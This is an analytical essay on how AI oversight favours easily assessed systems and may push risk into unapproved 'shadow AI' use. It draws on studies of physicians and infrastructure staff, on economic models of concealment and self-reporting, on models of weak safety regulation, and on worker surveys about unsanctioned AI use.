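# How AI oversight that favours easily assessed systems can push risk out of sight

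## What AI reviews look at, and the claim that they move risk

Employers, auditors and governments check many AI systems before people may use them or while they are in use. Some reviews consist of a form and a signature, others of months of testing. Reviewers judge a deployment, meaning a particular AI system put to a particular use by a particular organisation or person. They have to work from what people can write down, test or count, and critics argue that this leads them to favour systems that are easy to assess, while risk builds up in the ones that are not.

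Suppose a hospital network wants AI to schedule its operating rooms. The vendor supplies a manual, test results and a description of the data. A committee reads them and adds the tool to the hospital's list of approved AI. Meanwhile, several doctors paste patient notes into chatbots through their personal accounts to get a second opinion or a first draft of a letter. No committee has seen that use, so if the board asks how risky the hospital's AI is, the answer will cover the scheduling tool and omit the chatbots.

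The hospital is imaginary, but the doctors have real counterparts. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, analysed written answers that 357 Swedish physicians gave in December 2023 and January 2024. The physicians mostly used ChatGPT, through personal accounts and on their own devices. No hospital had bought these tools and nobody had certified them as medical devices. One physician entered information from complex radiology reports to produce letters that patients could understand. Another entered medical histories, examination findings and test results, with identifying details removed, and got back a list of possible diagnoses. (The survey admitted only physicians who already used AI, so it cannot tell how common any of this is.)

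The practice is usually called shadow AI. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes Silic and colleagues, who define it as "unsanctioned use of AI systems outside approved governance frameworks". It is one form of hidden use, meaning AI use that no reviewer knows about, whether or not anyone meant to conceal it.

### Legibility and safety

The underlying idea gets its name from the political scientist James Scott, who argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments struggle to tax or plan for a society they cannot read, and so they simplify it into something they can count. One of his examples is the French tax on doors and windows, which began in the 1790s and lasted into the twentieth century. Its inventor presumably reasoned that bigger houses have more openings. An assessor could count these from the street, without going inside to measure. Peasants responded by building and altering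 their houses to have as few openings as possible, and according to Scott the damage to rural health lasted more than a century.

Legibility, applied to AI, is how easily an outside reviewer can see and assess what a system does. It is a different property from safety, and the two can come apart in both directions:

| | Fairly safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Legible** | An operating-room scheduler with a manual, logs and test results | A credit score with complete paperwork that turns down sound borrowers from one district |
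| **Illegible** | A doctor's private chatbot questions about published research | A doctor's private chatbot questions about what is wrong with a particular patient |

The bottom row follows Petersson and colleagues, who place shadow AI on a spectrum from relatively low-risk exploration to potentially high-risk clinical use.

A reviewer who could judge safety directly would pass the systems in the left column and stop those in the right, while one who could judge only legibility would pass the top row. Real reviewers fall somewhere between, and their preference for legible systems is reasonable. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that oversight depends on being able to detect failures, which usually takes some understanding of a system's inputs, outputs and components and of how it responds to change. Its example is language models that alter code in complex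 software. Engineers can test the result, but nobody can meaningfully supervise the changes as they happen, because even the developers often do not understand what a change will do. Putting a person in the loop may then add only a "veneer" of oversight. So a committee may well be right to turn down an illegible system, but the effect on risk also depends on what the applicant does next.

### What each kind of review takes as its input

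Employer approval starts with a vendor or staff member telling the reviewer what a tool is for, what data it uses and how well it works. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines one widely used form for such descriptions, the FactSheet of the GovAI Coalition, an alliance of American state and local governments. The form has 23 open-ended questions for vendors who want to sell AI to public agencies. The researchers read 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. They found that the coalition mainly checks whether a sheet is complete and leaves each government to judge whether the answers are accurate or technically sound. They also found that vendors often saw the sheets as marketing.

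A public register is compiled from declarations, so its readers cannot tell which systems are missing. The GovAI Coalition, for example, keeps a register of completed FactSheets that agencies can search.

In a bias audit, an auditor takes a system's decisions in bulk, splits them by sex, race or another attribute, and compares the outcome rates. New York City requires this for some hiring software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of accountability methods, groups these audits with transparency for the public and policy-makers. It separates them from technical documentation, which goes to regulators and auditors and describes a system's architecture, data, metrics and limits. A bias audit needs records of the system's decisions, which a hospital can't provide when a doctor uses a private chatbot.

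Legal risk classes depend on a system's intended use. The EU's AI Act places heavier duties on systems meant for listed high-risk purposes and requires their makers to document them thoroughly enough for someone to assess compliance. Medical device law works similarly. Software for diagnosis or treatment needs a conformity assessment in the EU. In the United States, it generally needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration before anyone may market it for clinical use (Rader and Brownstein, 2026, *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*). Because both regimes start from the purpose for which a maker offers a product, a general-purpose chatbot can be used in patient care without having gone through either.

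Testing before release examines the model's own behaviour. Testers run the model on fixed sets of questions or, in red-teaming, try to provoke it into failing. These tests reveal things that no form would, but they take place before the hospital, the doctor and the patient notes are involved.

Auditors and testers are also limited by the measures that exist. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 computing papers. About 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. About 57% assessed the model and 43% its output, but only 25% assessed what happens between the output and the person using it (the categories overlap). This gap matters for the hospital because a doctor's over-reliance on a plausible diagnosis is a problem of that last kind. Every measure they found of dignity, solidarity or freedom covered the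 user, but these measures were among the remaining 10% or so. The main database search ended in August 2023, so newer measures are missing.

### The claim in three steps

The claim that review moves risk combines three statements:

1. Reviewers favour legible deployments over illegible ones that are no more dangerous.
2. Some people and firms with illegible deployments leave the review, or avoid entering it.
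3. Total risk therefore falls by less than the reviewers' records suggest, or even rises.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A committee might be biased towards good paperwork, but everyone it turns down might give up. Or some staff might bypass the committee, but only for uses so harmless that total risk hardly changes.

To test for a bias towards easily assessed systems, researchers would need to compare decisions on systems with similar risk but different paperwork. Neither Kuehnert and colleagues nor Rismani and colleagues did this. Their findings make the bias plausible because they show what reviewers receive and what researchers have learned to measure, but they do not show which systems get approved.

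Pandey and Saxena (2026) come closer to observing a filter directly in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*. Building on Scott, they examined 22 documents about a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, a police surveillance programme in Detroit and an ordinance on police surveillance technology in Oakland. They argue that agencies turn public participation into attendance counts, coded feedback and compliance records. A request to adjust a system can fit these categories more easily than a demand not to deploy it. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap", and they think it operates whether or not officials act in good faith. However, the study examines what residents tell agencies and offers no evidence that the owners of AI systems avoid review.

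Testing for avoidance requires a comparison over time, or between places with and without a review. Testing the effect on total risk requires counting harm both inside and outside the review's scope, and nobody counts the harm outside it.

Suppose AI contributes to 100 errors a year in a hospital, 60 through tools that the IT department knows about and 40 through private chatbots. The hospital sets up a review committee. A year later, the known tools account for 20 errors and the private chatbots for 55. The committee's figures show a fall of two thirds, but AI-related errors across the whole hospital have fallen by a quarter.

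The 15 additional hidden errors are displacement only if they would not have happened without the committee. Private chatbot use might have grown anyway, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all of the growth to the committee. The original 40 hidden errors cannot be displacement, because they predate the committee. They are a good reason to look harder, but they are not evidence that reviewing made things worse.

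Medicine has older examples of risk that was never visible. Rader and Brownstein recall that clinicians photographed wounds on personal phones and shared the pictures over messaging apps before secure systems for sharing images existed. Petersson and colleagues conclude that the Swedish physicians they surveyed mainly used shadow AI to make up for the lack of approved and accessible tools. Some of that use is displacement if a slow approval process caused the lack, but not if no hospital had tried to buy such a tool. The survey had no comparison group that could distinguish between these explanations.

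Selection is a different problem, which affects the committee's own figures. The fall from 60 errors to 20 may have come partly from better tools and partly from doctors who withdrew a risky tool but kept using it privately. Withdrawing that tool improves the average error rate of the remaining tools even though none of them has changed. Selection can also happen without displacement. If the doctors had stopped using the risky tool altogether, the committee's figures would look just as good, but the hospital would be safer. A board therefore cannot tell from a low error rate among approved tools which of these things happened.

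### Who argues that regulation moves AI risk, and who argues the opposite

Hugo Roger Paz, of Argentina's National University of Tucumán, makes the broadest version of the argument. The white paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) criticises risk-based regulation, which sorts AI systems into risk classes and sets duties for each class. Paz says this approach assumes that regulators can list the risks in advance, that causes and effects stay stable, and that rules act on systems from outside without changing how people behave. Paz thinks these assumptions fail because AI is part of a complex adaptive system, whose members learn and reorganise in response to the rules. Heavier duties for riskier classes give firms a reason to reduce their formal exposure instead of their impact. They can move functions to another organisation or jurisdiction, push risk onto downstream users,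 or switch to a less visible practice that does the same job. Risk then migrates "from visible to opaque actors", and compliance rises while harm stays where it was or appears elsewhere.

The white paper illustrates this with a scenario in which a regulator classes AI for hiring and credit as high-risk and requires bias audits, explanations and human oversight. Firms respond by splitting each decision system into a model that filters applicants, another that makes recommendations, a human check and a later review. Each part falls below the regulatory threshold. Auditors examine the parts separately and miss the discrimination that arises when they interact, and the human checker sees only the applicants who passed the filter. Small firms that cannot afford such an arrangement leave the market.

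This is a coherent account of how displacement could happen, but Paz made the scenario up. Paz says the pattern recurs in practice but gives no case or measurement. The manoeuvre would also be harder in the EU, where the AI Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use. Paz rightly stresses that an absence of visible violations does not prove an absence of harm, but a clean record is as consistent with regulation that worked as with regulation that failed, so it is not evidence for the theory.

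A companion paper, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025), tries to supply the missing evidence by analogy with research into why engineering students drop out. Students adapt to the rules of a curriculum much as firms might adapt to regulation. Paz acknowledges that AI governance largely lacks the rich data that universities have, and the behaviour of students who rearrange their courses is at best a reason to look for similar behaviour among AI firms. In the white paper, Paz accepts that documentation and audits can improve transparency and that risk-based rules are useful in limited contexts. Paz would keep regulation but make the rules provisional, so that regulators can revise them as they see how people respond.

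Writers on workplace AI make a narrower, more easily checked argument. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, cites recent work arguing that restrictive governance can encourage informal AI use and make risk worse. Rader and Brownstein, of Boston Children's Hospital, expect that where a hospital responds slowly and invests little in trust, physicians will "quietly route around governance", and unmet need and unmonitored risk will build up together.

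But the same two authors expect shadow AI to become less attractive where a hospital moves fast and involves clinicians and patients, as approved tools meet clinical needs. Review would then bring practice into the open, because a doctor with a good approved tool has less reason to use a private one. Their paper is a commentary, and they did not measure either effect. Kuehnert and colleagues reach a similar view from their interviews. They found the FactSheets weak as stand-alone assessments but useful for starting a conversation between vendor and agency, which can build the trust needed for fuller disclosure.

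Theory does not settle the dispute. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist who adapts the technology to a particular field. In the model, weak safety rules that bind only the specialist can backfire, while suitable standards that bind both companies can produce more safety and better performance than no regulation. The model covers how much safety companies build in, not whether doctors hide their use of chatbots, but it counts against any general rule that regulation merely shifts risk. The hospital doctor's decision to declare the chatbot depends heavily on whether doing so is likely to lead to a usable tool or a ban.

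## A model of when a review moves risk instead of reducing it

The doctor with the private chatbot has three options: submit it for review, keep using it without telling anyone, or stop. A simple model of this choice needs four quantities. The chatbot is worth v to the doctor, and getting it through review costs c. If the doctor hides it, someone finds out with probability p, and the doctor then pays a penalty F. The payoffs are:

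- review: v − c
- hidden use: v − pF
- giving up: 0

The doctor does best by using the chatbot secretly when the expected penalty, pF, is less than both c and v. If pF is greater than c, submitting the chatbot for review is better than hiding it. If pF is greater than v, the chatbot is not worth hiding, and the doctor either submits it or stops using it. A company deciding whether to declare a system faces the same comparison.

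None of these payoffs includes harm, because it falls mostly on patients or customers. The decision to hide a use therefore depends on how burdensome its review would be, not how dangerous it is. A harmless use may be hidden because its paperwork would take months, while a dangerous one with good records goes through review.

### Why review costs more for illegible systems

The vendor of the operating-room scheduler already has a manual and test results, so handing them over takes little work. The doctor has neither, and would have to keep a record of queries, test the answers and find out what the chatbot's maker does with patient data. The doctor may be unable to get some of the evidence, however much paperwork they do. In the United States, a company that handles patient data for a hospital has to sign a contract under the privacy law HIPAA, but Bello and Hastings (2026) note in *Governing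 Bring Your Own AI* that the makers of consumer AI tools generally do not sign one.

The cost c also includes the risk of refusal. If preparing an application costs k and reviewers refuse a share q of similar applications, then c = k + qv, because a refused applicant loses the value of the use, v. When v is 5, an application that costs 3 to prepare and has a 60% chance of refusal has an expected cost of 6, which is more than the use is worth. An applicant also shows the reviewer where to look, so carrying on after a refusal is riskier than never having applied.

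Illegibility may also lower p, because a system without logs or documents is often hard to find as well as hard to assess. There are exceptions, such as a private chatbot on a hospital computer, which is hard to assess but leaves traces in the network records. When a system is hard both to assess and to find, its owner has two reasons to hide it.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. An organisation has 100 uses of AI, each worth 5 to its owner. Sixty are legible, cause 1 unit of harm each and cost 1 to put through review. Forty are illegible, cause 4 units of harm each and cost 6 to put through review. The chance of detection is 0.1 and the penalty is 20, so the expected penalty is 2.

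| Option | Payoff for a legible use | Payoff for an illegible use |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Hidden use | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Giving up | 0 | 0 |

The owners of legible uses choose review, and the owners of illegible uses hide them. Before the review existed, total harm was 60 × 1 + 40 × 4 = 220. Suppose review halves the harm of each use that goes through it. Total harm falls to 190, but the reviewer's record includes only the 30 units from legible uses, not the 160 that illegible uses still cause.

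Harm has fallen by 14%, but the record makes the improvement look much larger. Average harm per known use has dropped from 2.2 to 0.5, mostly because the worst uses are no longer recorded.

With a penalty of 20, the review sorts uses by legibility for any chance of detection, p, between 5% and 25%. The owner of a legible use prefers review once p exceeds 5%, but the owner of an illegible use keeps hiding it until p reaches 25%.

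*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models whether companies that handle personal data under Indian law will comply with it. A company complies when k < ρ(F + L), where k is the yearly cost of compliance, F is the fine, L is the loss of reputation that comes with a penalty, and ρ is the probability that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it. In the illustration, compliance costs 100 million rupees, the fine is 2.5 billion and the loss of reputation is 1 billion, so complying pays whenever ρ is above about 3%. The survey concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. The 3% threshold is low because a sanction would cost a company 35 times as much as compliance. For the illegible uses above, the penalty is only about three times the cost of review.

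A ban is an extreme case, in which no review is available. If detection and the penalty stay as they are, the owners of all 100 uses hide them, total harm remains 220 and the record is empty. A ban with an expected penalty above 5 would end every use, including the harmless ones. Bello and Hastings model staff who use personal AI accounts at work, and likewise find that a ban on its own leaves risk close to where it started. However, this result follows from how they built the model. Only seven families of technical controls, such as software that stops confidential files from leaving the network, can reduce risk in it, and a ban includes none of them. They call the model directional rather than empirical, so it adds little evidence that bans fail.

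### The offset rate

The review has displaced risk only if harm from the hidden uses has risen. The offset rate is the rise in harm outside a review divided by the fall in harm inside it. Harm inside this review has fallen by 30 units. Each illegible use outside it still causes 4 units of harm, so the offset rate is zero. The reviewer no longer sees 160 units of harm, but the review has not added to them.

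Concealment could make each hidden use more harmful. A doctor who hides their use of a chatbot cannot report a near miss or ask a colleague to check its answers, and may move from a hospital computer to a phone with weaker security. The table shows the effect of raising the harm per hidden use.

| Harm per hidden use | Harm on the record | Hidden harm | Total harm | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
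| 4 | 30 | 160 | 190 | 0% |
| 4.75 | 30 | 190 | 220 | 100% |
| 5 | 30 | 200 | 230 | 133% |

At 4.75 the review achieves nothing overall, and at 5 it has backfired. The record is the same in all three cases.

A rise of only 19% in the harm per hidden use would cancel the benefit, because the review reaches the less harmful part of the organisation's AI. If the review removed 90% of the harm it reached instead of half, harm per hidden use would have to rise by 34%, from 4 to 5.35, before the benefit disappeared.

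The example also depends on illegible uses being the dangerous ones. If they caused only half a unit of harm each, a 25% increase through concealment would add 5 units of harm while the review saved 30, an offset rate of 17%. Either pattern is possible, so researchers have to measure offset rates, as some have done in fields such as tax and pollution control.

Two other assumptions affect the result in opposite directions. The first is that owners bear none of the harm. If they bore all of it, and harm and value were in the same units, they would get 5 − 2 − 4 = −1 from hiding an illegible use, so they would give it up. A doctor who worries about patients, or about being sued, is somewhere between these extremes. The second assumption is that giving up a use is harmless, but a doctor who stops using a chatbot still has to make the diagnosis, perhaps with less time or from a worse source.

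### When it pays to declare

The comparison between c and pF has a close precedent in the economics of law. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models when people will report their own offences. People choose whether to commit a harmful act that benefits them. An authority examines each person with probability p and fines offenders s, but anyone who reports their own offence instead pays a fine r with certainty. Offenders report themselves if and only if r is no greater than ps.

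If the authority sets r equal to ps, an offender expects to pay the same as before, so the same people commit the act. But the authority no longer has to examine the people who confess, so it gets the same deterrence for less money. People who dislike risk benefit too, because they pay a fixed sum instead of risking a larger one.

In the example above, pF is 2, so an owner would accept a cost of up to 2 to declare a use. Declaring a legible use costs 1 and declaring an illegible one costs 6, so the owner would declare only the legible uses. Kaplow and Shavell's authority could solve this by lowering r, because r is a fine that the authority sets. A reviewer has less freedom to lower c, because much of c is the cost of producing evidence, and a reviewer who stops asking for that evidence learns less about the system.

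Even with the right fine, self-reporting does not always save money, because someone has to process the reports. Kaplow and Shavell show that it saves money only if p times the cost of an examination exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of handling a report and its payment. At p = 0.1, an examination has to cost more than nine times as much as handling a report. Self-reporting may save nothing where enforcement consists of watching everyone at once. The police need about as many officers at the roadside even if some drivers announce that they are going to speed, and software that scans all of a hospital's network traffic costs about the same however many doctors declare their chatbots.

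Kaplow and Shavell also consider several offences of differing severity. In the cheapest arrangement, the authority most often examines people who report no offence and never examines those who admit to the worst offence. Reviewers who examine only declared systems do the reverse.

The two economists give three reasons why real people fail to report. The discount for owning up may be too small. Some people underestimate the risk or do not realise that a rule applies to them, like a firm that does not know one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance. Others know that detection is unlikely in their case. A doctor who has never heard of the rule does not weigh c against pF as the choice model assumes, so a heavier penalty will not change that doctor's behaviour until someone explains the rule.

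The theory leaves out the main benefit an AI review is supposed to bring, which is that a declared system can be made safer. In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, the harm is done by the time the offender reports it, and reporting only changes who pays what. They mention in a footnote that early warning of a toxic spill can limit the damage, and for AI systems still in use, that footnote may be the most important part.

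### Safety work that nobody measures

Risk can also grow in a system that has passed its review if the review changes what the owners work on. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why with the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes say teachers will drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. The paper also mentions a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve a performance rating.

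In the model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, and how tired the worker gets depends on the total. The employer can measure the first task, with some error, and pays a wage of αx + β, where x is the measurement, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed sum. Because only the first task earns a bonus, any positive bonus rate draws all of the worker's attention to it. With no bonus, the worker is still willing to do some work and to divide it as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even if the worker does not mind risk.

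The effect is weaker, or even reversed, when the tasks do not compete so directly. In the more general version, the best bonus for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ is the benefit of a little more work on the measured task, and B₂ is the benefit of a little more work on the unmeasured one. C₁₂ is how much harder extra work on one task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly extra work on the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. The bonus should be smaller if the tasks compete (C₁₂ is positive) and larger if work on one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative).

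Suppose the hospital's AI team can spend its time either on documents for the review committee or on watching how staff use the scheduler. Most of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected don't cover how people use a system's output, so the committee will probably have better evidence about the documents. If approval depends on the documents, the team has a reason to spend less time on the wards, and the assumption that review halves harm would then be too generous. But writing the documents might lead the team to discover faults it would otherwise have missed, in which case the review would improve both kinds of work. The theory doesn't establish which is more common.

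Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measurable work to one person and the rest to another, so that rewarding the measurable work cannot take time from the rest. Their model has one employer who sets the wage, while a reviewer usually controls only whether a system gets approval. The model also has no equivalent of hiding a whole system from the reviewer.

### Legibility as a choice

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, some tasks are harder to measure than others, but a company that builds AI can make its own system easier or harder to measure. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that decides both how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. Customers will buy only if the system reaches a minimum level of auditability. Beyond that minimum, more auditability costs money and makes evidence of harm more likely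 to reach a regulator, so the vendor provides only the minimum.

How much a vendor spends on reducing harm depends on its chance of getting caught. Customers who would find it expensive to switch have little use for evidence against their vendor, so they monitor it less, and the vendor does less to reduce harm. In an illustration with made-up parameters, the system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor reduces this to 37%, although eliminating the harm entirely would be best for society.

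This means that c in the choice model, the cost of reviewing a system, depends partly on decisions the system's maker took earlier, perhaps with the review in mind. It also raises a problem for a reviewer who wants to demand more. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a higher minimum reduces harm as long as the vendor keeps selling, because the vendor cannot sell without meeting it. The doctor with a private chatbot can avoid the minimum, though, and a stricter one makes the official route more expensive.

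### How a weak standard can lower safety

A rule can reduce safety even if nobody hides anything. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari show this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* with a game between a developer of general-purpose AI (the generalist, G) and a company that adapts it (the specialist, D). In the simplest version, safety is the only thing that matters to buyers, and play goes as follows:

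1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for each company, θ_G and θ_D.
2. The companies agree on the generalist's share of the revenue, δ.
3. The generalist builds the model to a safety level β₀, or abstains.
4. The specialist raises safety to β₁, or abstains.
5. The product earns rβ₁, which the companies share. If either has abstained, both get nothing.

Their payoffs are

U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

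U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company (they have nothing to do with the cost of review, c). Each company pays for its own part of the work, and the cost rises with the square of the amount.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. With no regulation, the generalist builds safety up to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25. The product's safety reaches 0.5 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875. The generalist has no reason to do less, because the specialist would still add only 0.25. If the generalist did nothing, its profit would fall to 0.125.

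Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to reach 0.49. The generalist can stop investing in safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway. Reaching 0.49 alone costs the specialist 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245. The rule has lowered safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

The drop can be larger than that. By the same formulas, with an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some minimum will reduce safety. They also find that a minimum can reduce safety in simulations where buyers care about performance as well as safety.

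Standards for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the generalist has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to reach 1, safety doubles from 0.5 to 1 and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both companies would like to agree to this without a regulator, but the agreement would not hold. Once the generalist had reached 0.5, the specialist could add only 0.25 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The generalist would then earn 0.125, less than with no agreement. Knowing this, it would not invest the extra amount. The standards solve this problem by binding both companies.

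Tsoy (2026) disputes the backfiring result in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which models one provider selling access to a language model to several competing firms. Accidents cost those firms money, and safety training reduces accidents at a rate based on research into how models improve with more data. In this model, a minimum standard for either the provider or its customers raises investment in safety, and weak standards do not backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler cost function and the fact that it does not directly model competition and bargaining. Strict standards reduce profits in Tsoy's model and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The analysis covers lower-impact errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks.

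Neither paper tests its model on data, so the disagreement is about which assumptions fit the AI industry better. Backfiring seems most plausible where a generalist can count on specialists to make up for its own neglect. Both models leave out hidden use. In Laufer and colleagues' game, companies either meet the standard or abstain, and the regulator can see how safe the product is. The work of making it safe moves from one company to the other.

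### When no risk moves

Taken together, these models imply that a review displaces no risk if all of the following are true:

- Either nobody gains by hiding, or hiding changes nothing. Nobody gains if pF is at least as large as c or v for every use, and if owners know the rule and judge the odds correctly. Hiding changes nothing if people go on using the same tools, as often and as carefully as before.
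- People who give up a use do not replace it with something risky that the review does not cover.
- The safety work that reviewers reward does not take time away from safety work they cannot see.
- A standard for one company does not let another company cut its own safety work. In Laufer and colleagues' game, backfiring is impossible if the specialist's minimum is at least as high as the safety level the companies would reach without regulation.

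These conditions are strict, and a review that fails some of them can still do a lot of good. For example, an offset rate of 20% leaves four fifths of the benefit. The hospital can check some of the conditions in advance, since it sets the penalty and can ask doctors how much work an application would take. The chance of detection is harder to estimate, because the hospital's records contain only the hidden uses that somebody found.

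## Unapproved AI tools and unreviewed uses of approved ones

Real hidden use often starts with less thought than in the choice model, where the doctor weighs the burden of a review against the risk of getting caught. For example, someone has a report to write, and the approved tool is slow or missing. They use a chatbot on a personal account, and nobody mentions it afterwards.

### From a task to a personal account

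The most detailed evidence on how this happens comes from *From Frontier to Shadow AI*. Between December 2025 and April 2026, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy, and water and sewerage services. They recruited interviewees through professional networks, and most were executives or senior managers. The interviews therefore mainly show what managers believe about their staff, although one interviewee admitted preparing a technical report with an unapproved tool. Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organisations reported that staff used unapproved AI. One put the share at close to 80 or 90% of people, which must have been a guess.

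The tasks were mostly writing and research. Staff drafted emails and training materials, looked up regulations, wrote code and uploaded spreadsheets for a quick summary. No interviewee knew of any hidden AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves. However, an organisation without software to detect such agents might not notice them.

Interviewees gave several reasons why staff had no good approved tool for these jobs. Some operators plan their spending four or five years ahead, so they had not budgeted for a technology that arrived halfway through a budget period. Company licences also cost money, unlike basic chatbots. One organisation still had databases from the 1980s, and at another the approved tools could not handle the data staff needed to use.

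Reviews cause only part of shadow AI use. They are the source of slow approval, but an operator that approved every AI tool on request would still have its old databases and fixed budget. The researchers list seven drivers of shadow AI but did not try to measure how much each contributes, so their interviews can't show how much hidden use a faster review would prevent.

Switching to a personal account takes almost no effort. One interviewee said, "Everybody has Gemini on their phone." Staff also had reasons to think nobody would mind. Leaders talked enthusiastically about AI, which some employees took as permission to experiment. Training covered data handling but rarely mentioned shadow AI. Some managers knew about the practice and tolerated it until they could supply a licensed replacement.

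A few employees had gone further and built their own systems that used a language model to answer questions about a collection of documents. Their IT department found out only when the employees wanted to share the results with colleagues. An employee gains little by declaring a tool that only they use.

In several organisations, staff were already using ChatGPT before any policy covered it, so oversight had not pushed them into it. They often continued after their employer bought an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, especially where they found that tool less capable or harder to get. This complicates the case for offering approved tools as a remedy, but the interviewees still thought that offering them reduced hidden use.

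None of them reported a major incident. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, regulatory submissions and, in one case, code containing personal information, which was a privacy breach. Several managers called the incidents minor because no customer data had leaked. The researchers object that a water or power company's internal documents can be a security risk even when they contain no customer data. They also worry that each harmless incident makes the next one seem more normal.

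### What the surveys count

Interviews with managers cannot establish how many workers use AI without approval. Researchers can try to estimate the number by surveying workers, but the surveys differ in their questions and respondents.

The largest survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). Academics lead it, but KPMG is a consultancy that sells advice on AI. Fieldwork began in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, and the survey covered more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. IT Brew's *Verizon's DBIR sees more 'self-inflicted' GenAI troubles* (2025) reports on a survey of executives by G-P, an employment-services company. Two more surveys appear in *49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned*,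 a web page that collects figures for company boards. BlackFog, which sells software to stop data leaks, commissioned one, and the other is from the research company Gartner.

| Survey | Who answered | What they answered about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG, from November 2024 | Over 32,000 workers in 47 countries | How often they had "used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines" | 44% of those who use AI at work had done so |
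| G-P, January 2025 | 2,850 executives worldwide | Whether they would use AI tools "even if they were not authorized" | 35% of business leaders would |
| BlackFog, November 2025 | 2,000 employees of UK and US organisations with over 500 staff | Whether they used AI tools that their employer had not sanctioned | 49% did |
| Gartner | Organisations | Whether they suspected or had confirmed that staff used prohibited public AI tools | 69% did |

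Gartner's figure of 69% is the highest, but it counts organisations, so one employee using a forbidden chatbot is enough to include a company of 10,000 people. The G-P figure covers what executives say they would do, not what they have done.

A writer could take figures from about a quarter to two thirds from the Melbourne team's survey. The team's 44% includes people who answered "rarely", and without them it falls to 31%. Both figures leave out the 27% of employees who never deliberately use AI at work. Including them lowers the 31% to roughly 23%. Among AI users whose employer had banned generative AI, the team reports that 67% broke the rules or did things such as uploading company information to a public tool.

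Most organisations that publish figures on shadow AI sell security products and benefit from large numbers, so their figures call for caution. BlackFog's 49% is not far from the Melbourne team's 44%, but the questions and samples differ too much for one to confirm the other. The choice of question seems to matter at least as much as who paid for the survey. Self-reporting also biases figures downwards, because some people will not admit to breaking a rule even in an anonymous survey.

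Many workers don't know the rules. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of AI users had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to, and 19% of employees did not know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI. Some employers have no approval process. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that only 38% of organisations in a 2026 study of data breaches required IT approval before anyone deployed AI, down from 45% a year earlier.

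Where an employer has no approval process, every AI tool is unapproved, but staff who use one are not avoiding review. The number of "unsanctioned" users can then rise because staff have adopted a new tool or because the employer has not yet classified an old one. AI use can be pushed outside a review process only where a working one exists, so a survey designed to detect this displacement would have to separate workplaces with a working process from the rest.

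### How a measure of AI use became a measure of hidden use

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's annual study of data breaches, found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15% the year before. It counted anyone who opened an AI service at least once every 15 days, "authorized or not", so the 45% includes an employee who opens the company's own licensed chatbot every Monday. People misread the 45% as a measure of unapproved use, and it became the best-known figure on shadow AI in 2026.

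Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), wrongly stated in its opening summary that the use of unapproved "shadow AI" had tripled to 45%. Further down, the release correctly described the figure as frequent use of AI tools. The trade publication Verdict and the security company LayerX both repeated the error. The web page with the BlackFog survey also repeated it, but its publisher later replaced the figure and posted a correction.

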